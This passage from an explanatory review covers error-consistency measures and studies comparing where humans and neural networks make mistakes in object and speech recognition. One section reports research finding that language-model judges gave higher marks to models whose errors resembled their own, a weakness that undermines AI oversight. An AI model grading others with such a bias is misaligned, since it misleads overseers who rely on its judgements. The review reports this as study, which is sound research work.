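Within a single set, pairs with higher EC usually also had higher MA, with rank correlations between 0.36 and 0.73 in 13 of the 14 sets. The exception was a set of plain colour pictures on which models averaged 98% accuracy, where joint errors were too rare for MA to mean much. Pooling all 14 sets obscured this relationship and produced a slightly negative correlation of −0.23, because the hard sets had high EC and low MA, while the easy sets had low EC and high MA. Comparing an EC from one experiment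 with an MA from another is therefore not very informative.

Sometimes researchers don't have the individual answers at all. Older papers often print only a confusion matrix, a table of how often an observer gave each answer to each category. For these cases, Xu and colleagues propose class-level error similarity (CLES), which they calculate in four steps:

1. For each observer, keep only the errors and count how often each true category received each wrong label.
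2. Turn the counts for each category into proportions, after adding 0.5 to every count so that rare errors don't produce zeros.
3. Measure how far apart the two observers' proportions are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical.
4. Add up these distances, giving more weight to categories with more errors, and convert the total *D* into a similarity, 1 ÷ (1 + *D*).

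In the bear example, Anna and the model have identical totals for cat, dog and book. If the totals for their other 50 errors also matched, their CLES would be a perfect 1, while their MA would still be 0.06. CLES shows whether two observers tend to make the same kinds of mistake, such as taking bears for cats, but not whether they make them on the same pictures.

The definition is also inconsistent, because the weights are the raw numbers of errors in the paper's main text but are divided by the total in the appendix. With raw numbers, doubling the size of the test would roughly double *D* and lower the score, even if the pattern of errors stayed the same. Only the appendix version allows comparisons between tests of different sizes.

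To see whether these scores reflect what happens inside a system, Xu and colleagues compared them with centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of how similarly two networks' internal layers respond to a set of inputs. Pairs of networks with similar errors generally had similar internal responses too. On photographs chosen for being hard for existing models, MA also distinguished Inception, whose internal responses were unlike those of other convolutional networks, while EC mostly did not. The researchers had no brain recordings, so they could only compare machines with each other, and their results don't show that a model with human-like errors works like a human brain.

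### A measure for language models

Language models often take multiple-choice tests, in which they assign a probability to each option. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a version of EC that uses these probabilities.

Critics object that EC doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers and that it ignores confidence. Under EC, a model that splits its probability 49% to 51% between two options appears to disagree completely with one that splits it 51% to 49%.

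For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and adds up the products. The sum is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. When every question has *m* options, the expected agreement is:

p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) ÷ (m − 1)

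Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Dividing by m − 1 reflects the assumption that two unrelated models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. The final score comes from the same kappa formula as before. If there are only two options and each model just names one of them, CAPA is identical to EC.

CAPA also works with plain answers by giving the chosen option a probability of 1. In the bear example, Anna and the model gave the same answer on 700 + 76 = 776 pictures. The expected agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² ÷ 3 = 0.583, so CAPA is 0.46. It falls between the EC of 0.73 and the MA of 0.06 because it combines agreement on right and wrong answers.

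The assumption about wrong answers makes sense for exam questions, where option B in one question is unrelated to option B in the next. It suits picture labels less well, because CAPA, unlike MA, does not adjust for observers who favour certain labels.

Using probabilities also makes a low CAPA score ambiguous, because it can mean that two models make different mistakes or that both are unsure. For example, suppose two identical models give 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question. Answers drawn from these probabilities would match 52% of the time, which is exactly the expected agreement, so the models' CAPA is 0.

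Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models, sorted into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After allowing for accuracy, the correlations between marks and similarity of mistakes were between 0.35 and 0.65.

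In a further experiment, stronger models were trained on answers from weaker ones. The stronger model gained most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, which fits the older argument that independent errors are useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The study shows that language models were becoming more like each other, but it includes no people, so it doesn't show whether they were becoming more like humans.

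### Error consistency as copying

An EC of 0.40 has no obvious everyday meaning. Klein and colleagues, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, supply one. Imagine that Ben copies Anna's outcome on some share *p* of the pictures, so that he is right when she is right and wrong when she is wrong. On the rest he works independently, with the same accuracy as hers. They always match on the copied pictures, and match at the chance rate of 62.5% on the others:

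observed agreement = p + (1 − p) × 0.625

Substituting this into the kappa formula cancels everything except *p*. Anna and Ben's EC of 0.40 is what we would see if Ben copied 40% of Anna's outcomes and his remaining 60% were independent of hers.

If the accuracies differ, EC is the copied share multiplied by a correction factor *f*. For a reference observer with accuracy *a* and a copier with accuracy *b*:

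f = [1 − a² − (1 − a)²] ÷ [1 − ab − (1 − a)(1 − b)]

With Anna at 75% and the first model at 90%, *f* is 0.375 ÷ 0.300 = 1.25, so their EC of 0.25 corresponds to a copied share of about 20% if the model is copying Anna. If Anna were copying the model, *f* would be 0.60 and the copied share 42%, so anyone who reports a copied share has to state which observer is the reference. In comparisons with people, the reference is normally the person.

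The correction narrows the gap between people and the network in the shape-and-texture result. With people at 77.5% accuracy and ResNet-50 at 18%, *f* is about 0.52, so an EC of 0.068 corresponds to a copied share of about 13%. People have similar accuracies to one another, so their EC of 0.331 corresponds to a copied share of roughly 33%. These rough estimates from average accuracies suggest that people resembled each other about two and a half times as much as the network resembled them, compared with nearly five times on the raw scores.

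The copying model is a useful way to interpret EC, and it lets researchers simulate an experiment before they run it. But the observers in these experiments don't copy each other. Two observers who both struggle with dark pictures will have a positive EC even if nothing else links them. The model also cannot describe a negative EC.

### How wide the error bars are

Researchers had usually reported EC as a single number, but Klein and colleagues calculate an interval around it by *bootstrapping*. In the example, this means drawing 1,000 pictures at random from the original 1,000, with repeats allowed, and recalculating EC. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

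For Anna and Ben, a standard approximation gives an interval for their EC from about 0.34 to 0.47. With the same EC but only 160 pictures, the interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.56. In simulations with a true EC of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 pictures. That width is about the same as the whole difference between people and machines in the data they then examined.

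Intervals are widest when observers are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In small experiments, the EC estimates at these extremes are also too low. When the data contain few errors, some of the random selections will include no errors by one of the observers. EC is then 0 whatever the other observer did, which lowers the average.

Klein and colleagues also provide a test of whether an EC differs from chance. They simulate many pairs of unrelated observers with about the same accuracies as the real pair, and count how often a simulated EC is at least as far from 0 as the real one. By this test, the best of the 52 models agreed with human participants more than chance would explain in most conditions.

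### What survived the re-analysis

The 52 models came from model-vs-human, a public collection of answers by people and models to pictures altered in 17 ways. Usually four to six people had judged each kind of alteration, with 160 to 640 pictures at each strength of alteration. A model's overall score is averaged first over people, then over strengths, then over kinds of alteration. Klein and colleagues repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times on resampled data.

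People agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them, and the uncertainty was too small to explain the difference. However, two people also tend to have more similar accuracies than a person and a model, which raises the maximum EC they can reach. The intervals account for chance variation in the data but not for this bias, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from accuracy.

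The ranking of models was much less certain. A vision transformer trained with CLIP scored highest, but every model's interval overlapped its neighbours' intervals. The rough order was still fairly stable. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones. Klein and colleagues interpret this as an 88% chance that a pair of models keeps its order. Since tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, the figure should be about 94%. The data are enough to distinguish a model near the top from one near the bottom, but not models with adjacent ranks.

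Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious test, so the ranking may be slightly more reliable than it looks. All of the models were tested on the same pictures, so an unusually hard batch would tend to lower their scores together. An interval for the *difference* between two models would cancel some of this shared variation and might distinguish a few more pairs. However, resampling pictures doesn't show how much the scores would change with different volunteers, which could matter a lot with only four to six people.

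Klein and colleagues then examined the 30 models with the highest EC on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain and includes EC as one of its measures. A CLIP-trained vision transformer again came first, but any of the top ten could have been second.

This part of the evidence is weaker because Brain-Score doesn't store models' answers to individual pictures, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them with the copying model. They also didn't know the models' accuracies, so they used the middle of the range each published score allowed. The exact widths depend on these guesses, but the general finding is plausible because the benchmark draws on the same human data as the 52-model comparison.

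### How hard the pictures should be

Klein and colleagues give somewhat inconsistent advice about difficulty. To make EC easy to interpret, they recommend pictures that people get right half of the time, but for practical experiments they recommend an accuracy of around 75% and no more than 90%, with at least 1,000 trials per observer.

The case for 50% is that when the person is right exactly half of the time, *f* equals 1 whatever the model's accuracy, so EC equals the copied share. At 75%, *f* is 0.83 for a model with 60% accuracy and 1.25 for a model with 90%. If both had copied 20% of the person's outcomes, their ECs would be 0.17 and 0.25, and the more accurate model would look more human even though both copied the same share. Harder pictures also produce more errors. At an EC of 0.40, two people who are each right 50% of the time would both be wrong on 350 of 1,000 pictures, compared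 with 138 at 75%, so MA would be based on far more pictures.

The main argument for aiming at 75% accuracy is that it keeps volunteers motivated. People who get half the pictures wrong become discouraged, and psychophysicists have long aimed for a level that keeps them trying without making the task too easy. In a two-choice task, 50% is unusable because guessing alone produces it, but with 16 categories a person who scores 50% is still recognising some of the pictures.

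Strong models are another reason to prefer a human accuracy of 75%. Setting it at 50% fixes *f* but doesn't remove the upper limit on EC, which falls as the model's and the person's accuracies move apart. A model at 90% can reach an EC of 0.50 with a person at 75%, but only 0.20 with a person at 50%, because half of that person's answers are wrong and the model doesn't make enough mistakes to match them.

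*f* depends only on the two accuracies, which every experiment already measures, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Researchers can test people at around 75% accuracy, divide EC by *f*, and report the copied share together with the highest possible EC.

With 1,000 pictures and accuracies near 75%, an error consistency (EC) of 0.40 has a margin of about 0.07 on either side, which is small enough to distinguish it from 0.25. Measuring the difference between two models' ECs to within 0.02 under the same conditions would take roughly 20,000 pictures, if the two estimates are treated as independent. Testing both models on the same pictures should reduce that number, but few volunteers will view even a fraction of that many.

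## Experiments with distorted images

Much of the evidence on shared errors in vision comes from experiments in which people and models name the objects in the same distorted photographs. Between 2018 and 2021, the best models caught up with people in accuracy on these photographs, but for most kinds of distortion they still misidentified objects in different photographs than people did. A 2026 re-analysis found that which type of model makes the most human-like errors depends on how hard the photographs are for people.

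### The model-vs-human experiments

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with the CNNs ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. It reported twelve experiments with 82,880 trials in total, each experiment altering the images in a different way and usually testing five or six observers. Observers saw each image for 200 ms, then a noise mask for 200 ms, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The mask limited feedback from later to earlier stages of the brain's visual processing, which made the comparison fairer because the networks have no such feedback.

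Some of the alterations are familiar, such as blur, rotation, low contrast and random noise. Others exist only in laboratories. High-pass filtering keeps only fine detail. Phase scrambling shifts the wave patterns that make up an image, so that its parts no longer line up. "Eidolon" distortions warp an image locally until the objects lose their shape.

People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and phase scrambling and a larger one for noise, blur, rotation and eidolons. Their mistakes also differed. As the distortions got stronger, people kept using all 16 answers about equally often, while the networks came to give a few answers much more often than the rest. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 called almost everything a bottle, so it got almost everything except bottles wrong and its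 errors could not match people's.

These data could not show whether two people fail on the same picture, because different observers had seen different pictures. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) therefore repeated the twelve experiments and showed the same pictures to all four people in each experiment. They added five more sets of pictures, with five to ten observers each: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The resulting model-vs-human collection contains 85,120 answers from 90 observers.

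Four people is a small group compared with online surveys, but psychophysicists often prefer a few observers who each complete many trials under tightly controlled conditions. Each person in the twelve repeated experiments judged 1,120 or 1,280 pictures.

### Accuracy caught up, but shared errors mostly did not

The 52 models in the 2021 comparison varied in design, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from about one million to 940 million images. The averages below leave out undistorted pictures and distortion levels at which people were right less than 20% of the time.

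| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (CNN) | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 (CNN) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet (CNN) | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

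Noisy Student and ViT-L were both more accurate than people on average, which no model had been three years earlier. Noisy Student was almost twice as accurate as AlexNet, but its errors overlapped with people's hardly more than AlexNet's did. Its high accuracy can't explain its low error consistency (EC), because a model with 82.9% accuracy could still have reached an EC of about 0.65 if people averaged about 70%.

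The averages combine two groups of picture sets with different results. On twelve sets, including noise, contrast, rotation and the eidolons, the best models were more accurate than people, but the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like than those of less accurate ones. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, shape-and-texture pictures and blur), people were still more accurate than the models. A model's accuracy on these five sets predicted its EC with people almost perfectly, and models with very large training sets came much closer to people. On sketches, CLIP and SWSL came close to the level of agreement between people.

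Geirhos and colleagues count the results on the five sets as a partial success, and they are probably right to some extent. But part of the link between accuracy and EC is arithmetic. When people are right more than half of the time, a more accurate model gets a higher EC even if it does not copy a larger share of their outcomes.

Most models' errors were far more like each other's than like people's. On sketches, ResNet-50 had an EC of 0.74 with VGG-16, another CNN trained on ImageNet, and 0.67 with a small vision transformer. When the researchers compared ResNet-50 with the same network trained on pictures with painted textures, EC fell to 0.44 on sketches and 0.10 on edge drawings, but on silhouettes it fell only from 0.71 to 0.67. Training data therefore seem to shape a model's errors at least as much as its design does, perhaps because models trained on the same pictures learn the same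 shortcuts.

CLIP's lead is harder to explain. It was trained on more data than most models, but Noisy Student was trained on almost as much and scored poorly on EC. Better labels might also have explained the lead, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. To test this, the team used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more human-like than one trained on the original labels. CLIP's training method alone did not explain the lead either, because a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did badly on most of the distortions. The combination of training method and model design seems to matter.

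The accuracy finding has held up on LAION-C, although Li and colleagues found that older ResNets were still far less accurate than people on its more complex distortions.

### Children make the same errors as adults

People might fail on the same pictures because they have all spent decades looking at similar scenes. If so, young children should make different mistakes from adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They made the task a game in which each player trained as a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide. A picture appeared for 300 ms, followed by a mask, and the child pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet. Some children saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), some saw eidolons, and others shape-and-texture pictures.

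Children aged 4 to 6 made more mistakes than adults even on undistorted pictures, mainly because of a few categories. They recognised 36% of the undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but were nearly as good as adults at recognising aeroplanes. Relative to each group's accuracy on undistorted pictures, noise reduced children's accuracy about as much as adults'.

Children and adults also misidentified many of the same pictures. With noise, the average EC between people from different age groups (4 to 6, 7 to 9 and adult) was 0.361, compared with 0.127 between people and five neural networks. Human-like errors therefore seem to be present by about the age of five. It remains unclear whether they are inborn or form in the first few years, because the task was unsuitable for children under four.

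Children also seem to need less data than machines use. Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child has seen by counting every fixation, or pause of the eyes, as a new image. That gives about 779 million for a 13- to 15-year-old. The only network with similar robustness for the amount of data it used had processed 7.2 billion images during training, counting repeats. The estimate for children is rough, but consecutive fixations often land on nearly the same scene, so correcting for this would make the difference larger.

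The individual EC figures are less reliable than the overall contrast. Only three adults took part in the noise experiment. Each person saw at most 80 pictures at each noise level, and children could stop after any block of 20. The researchers used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which probably raised people's accuracy. All five networks were CNNs, so the study doesn't show how CLIP, the most human-like model in 2021, would compare with children.

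### A scale of difficulty based on people

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), Xu and colleagues put different distortions on a common scale based on human accuracy. They used 14 of the 17 model-vs-human sets, which gave 65 distorted conditions, each a particular distortion at a particular strength. They calculated an "OOD score" for each condition as follows:

1. Take each person's accuracy *a* and convert it to a logit, ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)).
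2. Average the logits of the people who saw the condition.
3. Subtract the average logit for undistorted pictures.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the logits for undistorted pictures.

The result is an effect size called Glass's Δ. Accuracies on clear pictures bunch up just below 100%, so the logit is used to spread them into a roughly normal distribution. It also makes a fall from 90% to 80% count for about twice as much as a fall from 50% to 40%. Dividing by the spread for undistorted pictures, rather than the spread for each distortion, keeps the unit the same across distortions.

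For undistorted pictures, the average logit was 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89.5%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If everyone who saw a condition had the same accuracy, its score would be:

| Accuracy | Logit | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 2.14 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | −3.7 |
| 50% | 0 | −7.6 |
| 25% | −1.10 | −11.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

Every condition shares the same baseline and unit, so the score ranks conditions exactly as their average logits do. It is human accuracy on a different scale, so it measures how hard pictures are for people to recognise, not how unfamiliar they are. Sketches may look quite unlike photographs, but they score as barely shifted because people recognised them about as well as undistorted pictures.

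Xu and colleagues then fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores, and four curves gave the best fit. They treat these as four regimes:

- Reference: undistorted pictures and those that people find about as easy.
- Near-OOD: people's accuracy falls moderately.
- Far-OOD: accuracy falls a long way, at different rates for different distortions.
- Extreme-OOD: people are reduced to guessing.

The boundaries are less certain than the ordering. The scores depend on which distortion strengths the original experimenters chose, so a gap between two groups may mean only that nobody tested the strengths in between. The researchers suspect that sparse sampling explains why the far regime is poorly defined. More experiments at intermediate strengths could move the boundaries or remove one.

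Human errors change along the scale. In the near regime, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong label, as if the distortion had suggested a particular alternative. Xu and colleagues call this a "false lead". In the far regime, people still agreed to some extent on which pictures were hard, but agreed much less on the wrong label. In an extreme case, at 5% contrast, people's EC with one another was exceptionally high, but they rarely chose the same wrong answer.

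People's confusions between categories were also more similar across conditions in the same difficulty regime than across conditions with the same kind of distortion. Some of this similarity may be artificial, because the 0.5 added to each count, as in CLES, dominates when there are few real errors.

### Why pictures at chance level have to go

People did no better than chance in 11 of the 65 conditions, and these 11 form the extreme regime. Including them would distort any comparison of errors. If two people guess among 16 categories, each is right about once in 16 pictures, and which pictures they get right is mostly luck. Their EC with each other is therefore close to 0, and so is any model's EC with them, however human-like its vision is. Averaging in such conditions pulls every model's score towards 0 and shrinks the differences between models. A score that divides by the agreement between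 people is distorted even more, because the divisor is close to 0 and the result can take almost any value.

A model may still recognise these pictures, unlike people. Accuracy would already show this difference, so measuring agreement as well would add nothing.

Researchers can set different cut-offs for human accuracy. The 2021 benchmark drops any condition in which people are right less than 20% of the time, while the extreme regime contains only conditions in which people do no better than chance. Pictures at 3% contrast fall between the two cut-offs because people recognised them more often than they would by guessing, but less than 20% of the time.

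### Which models err most like people

Xu and colleagues tested 31 models: 13 CNNs, nine they class as vision transformers, and nine vision-language models. The vision-language models are versions of CLIP and one version of BLIP, a similar model trained partly on machine-written captions. None of them is a chat model, so the results don't directly show how current chat models fail.

For each condition, the researchers averaged a model's EC and misclassification agreement (MA) with people, then divided the result by the same average between people. A ratio of 1 means the model agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. They chose one condition for each distortion in each regime, averaged the ratios and ranked the models.

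| Regime | Ranking by similarity to human errors |
|---|---|
| Reference | Not ranked: too few errors to compare |
| Near-OOD | CLIP/BLIP and CNNs ahead of vision transformers |
| Far-OOD | CLIP/BLIP and vision transformers ahead of CNNs |
| Extreme-OOD | Excluded: people are guessing |

The paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and transformers, but its abstract, results and discussion support the order in the table.

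No model reached the human ceiling in either regime. The ranking of CNNs changed most. They had high EC and MA with people under mild noise, but their EC fell almost to 0 under strong noise or blur. Vision transformers were often more accurate than CNNs on clear pictures, but their errors on mildly distorted pictures were the least human-like of the three groups.

One proposed explanation is that CNNs rely heavily on texture. Mild distortion leaves texture and shape partly intact, and the two usually indicate the same object, so relying on texture often gives the same answer as relying on shape. Strong distortion destroys fine texture first and leaves coarse shapes, which transformers seem to use more. This explanation is plausible, but the rankings don't test it because no experiment varied texture and shape separately within a regime.

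Unequal accuracy may also explain some of the CNNs' fall. If people recognise half the pictures and a network recognises one in ten, the EC between them can't exceed 0.20, even if the network succeeds only where people do. The ratio corrects for how much people agree with each other, but not for this limit.

The family labels are also a problem. CLIP and BLIP learned from much larger collections than the CNNs, nearly all of which were trained only on ImageNet, so their lead could come from data, language or both. Xu and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of design and training. They also count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, as a transformer. The conditions they list don't include silhouettes, edge drawings or shape-and-texture pictures, three of the five sets on which large training collections had helped most in 2021. The safest conclusion is that a ranking from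 one level of difficulty may not hold at another, and that pooling mild and severe distortions could put either CNNs or transformers ahead.

### Degraded speech

Hearing researchers have distorted speech in similar ways since the 1950s. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) applied eight of these distortions to recorded English sentences and tested four speech recognisers, published between 2014 and 2020, on the results. They cut each recording into short windows, altered every window, rejoined them and counted the words each recogniser got wrong. They repeated this with windows of different lengths and compared the shape of the resulting error curve with curves from earlier experiments on people.

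For five distortions, the curves were much alike. When every window of speech is played backwards, for example, people understand it perfectly if the windows last 5 to 50 ms, and can still follow some of it beyond 100 ms. The recognisers broke down at similar lengths. They also resembled people when the researchers:

- shuffled the sound within each window;
- speeded speech up or slowed it down;
- reduced it to coarse blocks of time and pitch, like a pixelated photograph;
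- combined the slow changes in loudness from speech with the fine structure of noise, or the reverse.

Results varied between recognisers when noise or silence replaced parts of the recording. The wav2vec 2.0 model, trained partly on unlabelled sound, came closest to the human curve.

All four recognisers failed in the same way on "repackaged" speech, which is compressed in short pieces with silence added after each one. For example, a program might squeeze each 100 ms of speech into 50 ms, then add 50 ms of silence to restore the original pace. People find heavily compressed speech hard to follow, but they understand much more when these silences are added. The recognisers got steadily worse as the silences grew longer, with no recovery at the point where people improve. Adolfi and colleagues searched a wide range of compression rates and window lengths and found no setting that produced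 the human pattern.

These comparisons are coarser than those in vision. The researchers compared the curves by eye and had no record of which sentences people and recognisers each got wrong. In David Green's terms, the method is molar, so a recogniser could match the human curve and still mishear different words. A clear mismatch, such as the one for repackaged speech, still shows that a recogniser errs differently from people, because a system that erred as people do would also reproduce the human curve. Newer recognisers might do better, although Adolfi and colleagues expected that more training or larger networks would not be enough.

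### A shared error need not have a shared cause

The speech study also offers an alternative explanation for its own successes. If the information needed to recognise a word lies in particular parts of the signal, destroying those parts will harm any listener that uses them, however it processes them afterwards. The same applies to pictures. When a person and a network both fail to recognise an elephant because a sticker hides most of it, EC counts that as agreement.

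Matching wrong answers are stronger evidence, but they can also have different causes. For example, a person and a network might both label a blurred photograph of a bear on a lawn "dog", the person because the outline looks like a dog's and the network because most of its training pictures with grass contained dogs. The errors match on both EC and MA, but the person would stop making this mistake if the outline were sharper, while the network would stop if the lawn were replaced with snow. More trials with the same blurred photographs would not separate the two causes.

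Huber and colleagues liken robustness in people and large networks to flight, which evolved separately in bats, birds and insects. Similar errors could also arise separately in people and networks.

Repackaged speech is a good example of why mismatches remain better evidence than matches. The added silence contains no words, so people's improvement must depend on how they process the signal's timing, and the four recognisers evidently process it differently. With photographs, a change in agreement as distortion increases can provide similar evidence. The CNNs that made human-like errors under mild noise but not under strong noise were probably using different information from people all along.

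## Experiments that limit what people can see

Brief viewing and peripheral vision limit what a person can see but don't affect a standard image model. When people only briefly see objects in unusual poses, they can be as inaccurate as image classifiers but still make different mistakes. A larger experiment in February 2026 tested viewing times from 8.3 to 267 ms, and people's errors did not become especially similar to those of neural networks at any of them.

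Results are hard to interpret when an experiment limits what people can see but does not limit the network in the same way. A person may see a photograph for only 50 ms before a mask interrupts their processing, while the network receives every pixel and finishes its calculation. If they then fail on different photographs, they may recognise objects in different ways, or the person may have had less visual information and less time to process it.

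### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, approaches this problem with a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies watching a puppet show stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, so they seem to expect things to fall. They seem to drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity.

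Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the human capacity for language.

People and networks face different obstacles. Human vision is sharp and colourful at the centre of gaze but blurry and nearly colourblind further out, whereas a digital picture can be equally sharp everywhere. A classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels, while people can describe a picture however they like. Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer:

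- Put human limits on the machine, for example by passing its input through a simulated retina.
- Put machine limits on people, such as brief displays or a fixed list of answers.
- Give people and machines different versions of the task when identical conditions would favour one of them.

Experiments with cropped photographs show why a benchmark may need different versions for people and networks. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch that shows its cockpit and a wheel, but they fail abruptly if the patch shrinks slightly. Networks got worse only gradually on the same patches. This may be because the experimenters had chosen the patches to suit people, rather than because of a fundamental difference. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the test with patches chosen to suit a network,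 and its accuracy also dropped abruptly.

Funke and colleagues recommend five checks for any comparison of this kind:

1. Isolate the property in question, because people and networks differ in many ways at once.
2. Match the conditions as far as possible and state the differences that remain.
3. Distinguish a method that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary.
4. Test whether the conclusion holds for other tasks and pictures.
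5. Guard against interpreting a machine's behaviour in human terms.

Viewing time is one of their examples of a condition that experimenters can't match.

They show why the last three checks are needed by using a task in which people and networks judge whether a line drawing contains a closed outline. People were right 88.4% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on the task reached 99.95%. Changing the colour or thickness of the lines reduced the network's accuracy almost to chance in some tests, which suggests it hadn't learned what a closed outline is. Another network, restricted to patches 33 pixels wide, still reached nearly 90%, apparently by looking for loose ends. The task can therefore be done without following the whole outline, even if people do follow it.

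The two papers disagree about a task that Firestone considered a real gap in competence. Several CNNs had failed to learn whether two shapes in a drawing were the same or different. On one such problem, the best of them failed even with a million examples, while people needed six. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models that reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the same collection, with 28,000 examples per problem. This result is consistent with Firestone's claim that networks learn such rules inefficiently, but it contradicts any claim that they can't learn them. Funke and colleagues add that people come to the test with a lifetime of visual experience, so even comparing six examples with thousands isn't quite fair.

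Psychologists can also overestimate human ability. Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics often hold machines to this inflated standard. Firestone similarly argues that a small child would almost certainly do badly on Brain-Score's behavioural tests despite having a human brain. Error consistency (EC) may be less prone to this problem than accuracy, since Huber and colleagues found that young children made more mistakes than adults but largely on the same noisy pictures.

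*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between competence and performance to language models. The distinction matters most to scientists who want to know whether a network works like the human visual system. An engineer who has to predict when a car's camera will miss a cyclist needs to know how the network performs on the road, whether or not it could recognise the cyclist under fairer conditions.

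### Testing people at a glance

Neural networks are good at predicting activity in the visual cortex of primates, yet they make mistakes on different pictures than people do. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) tested a possible explanation for both findings. Under this explanation, networks resemble the first sweep of signals through the visual system, which runs in one direction, from the eye towards higher areas of the brain. The differences between networks and people would arise later, when signals flow back and memory or personal habits influence the answer.

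This "reconciliation hypothesis" predicts that people's EC with networks should be close to 0 at the shortest exposures, when they can only guess. EC should peak at an exposure that is long enough for the first sweep but too short for much later processing, then fall as that later processing takes over.

Observers sorted photographs into eight categories: aeroplane, bike, boat, car, bear, bird, dog and elephant. Each trial had four steps:

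1. A small square marked the centre of the screen for 250 ms.
2. A photograph appeared for one of six durations, from 8.3 ms (a single frame of the display) to 267 ms.
3. A mask of grey noise replaced it for 200 ms.
4. Eight buttons appeared on a touchscreen, and the observer had to tap one within 800 ms of the photograph's disappearance.

Each observer completed 5,760 trials over two visits of about two hours. The paper reports eight observers in one place and nine in another. A third of the photographs were intact, a third had random noise and a third were blurred. The ten networks made almost no mistakes on intact photographs, so the main results come from the noisy and blurred ones. The most modern networks averaged 86.6% with noise and 82.6% with blur.

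The ten networks all came from the model-vs-human collection and included AlexNet, ResNet-50, Noisy Student and two CLIP models. Another, BagNet, classifies pictures from small local patches and served as a check because its method should be unlike people's. Each network processed each picture once, and Klein and colleagues compared that answer with people's answers at every exposure.

People who saw an image for 17 ms were right about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. At 267 ms, they averaged 94.7% on intact photographs, 90.8% with noise and 87.0% with blur. At shorter exposures, blur was clearly harder than noise, perhaps because the brain needs feedback from higher areas to fill in missing detail.

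EC between people and networks did not peak as predicted. It was about 0 at 8.3 ms, rose with exposure and never exceeded 0.4, a level already seen in earlier work with longer exposures. From 17 ms onwards, people agreed with each other more than with the networks. Analysing only the faster half of the responses, which were 80 ms quicker on average, did not meaningfully change the results.

### How much the brief exposures rule out

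The brain keeps processing a photograph after it disappears, so a 17 ms exposure allows far more than 17 ms of processing. Klein and colleagues estimate the processing time from how long observers took to respond, which was a median of 694 ms after the photograph appeared. In a separate test, tapping a highlighted button took 367 ms, which leaves roughly 300 ms for recognition and choice. Signals need about 100 ms to reach the brain area that responds to particular objects, so about 200 ms remain for feedback.

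That is less time than in earlier experiments, but Klein and colleagues acknowledge that some feedback may still have occurred, possibly while observers were already preparing to move. Recordings of brain activity or very fast eye movements could capture a decision earlier than a finger movement can.

Unequal accuracy also limits EC at the shortest exposures. If a person is right 40% of the time and a network is right 85% of the time, their EC can't exceed about 0.21, so any extra similarity at 17 ms would be hard to see. But the limit rises quickly as people improve, reaching 0.69 when the person is right 75% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for a peak. The hypothesis also predicts that EC will fall at longer exposures, and it did not.

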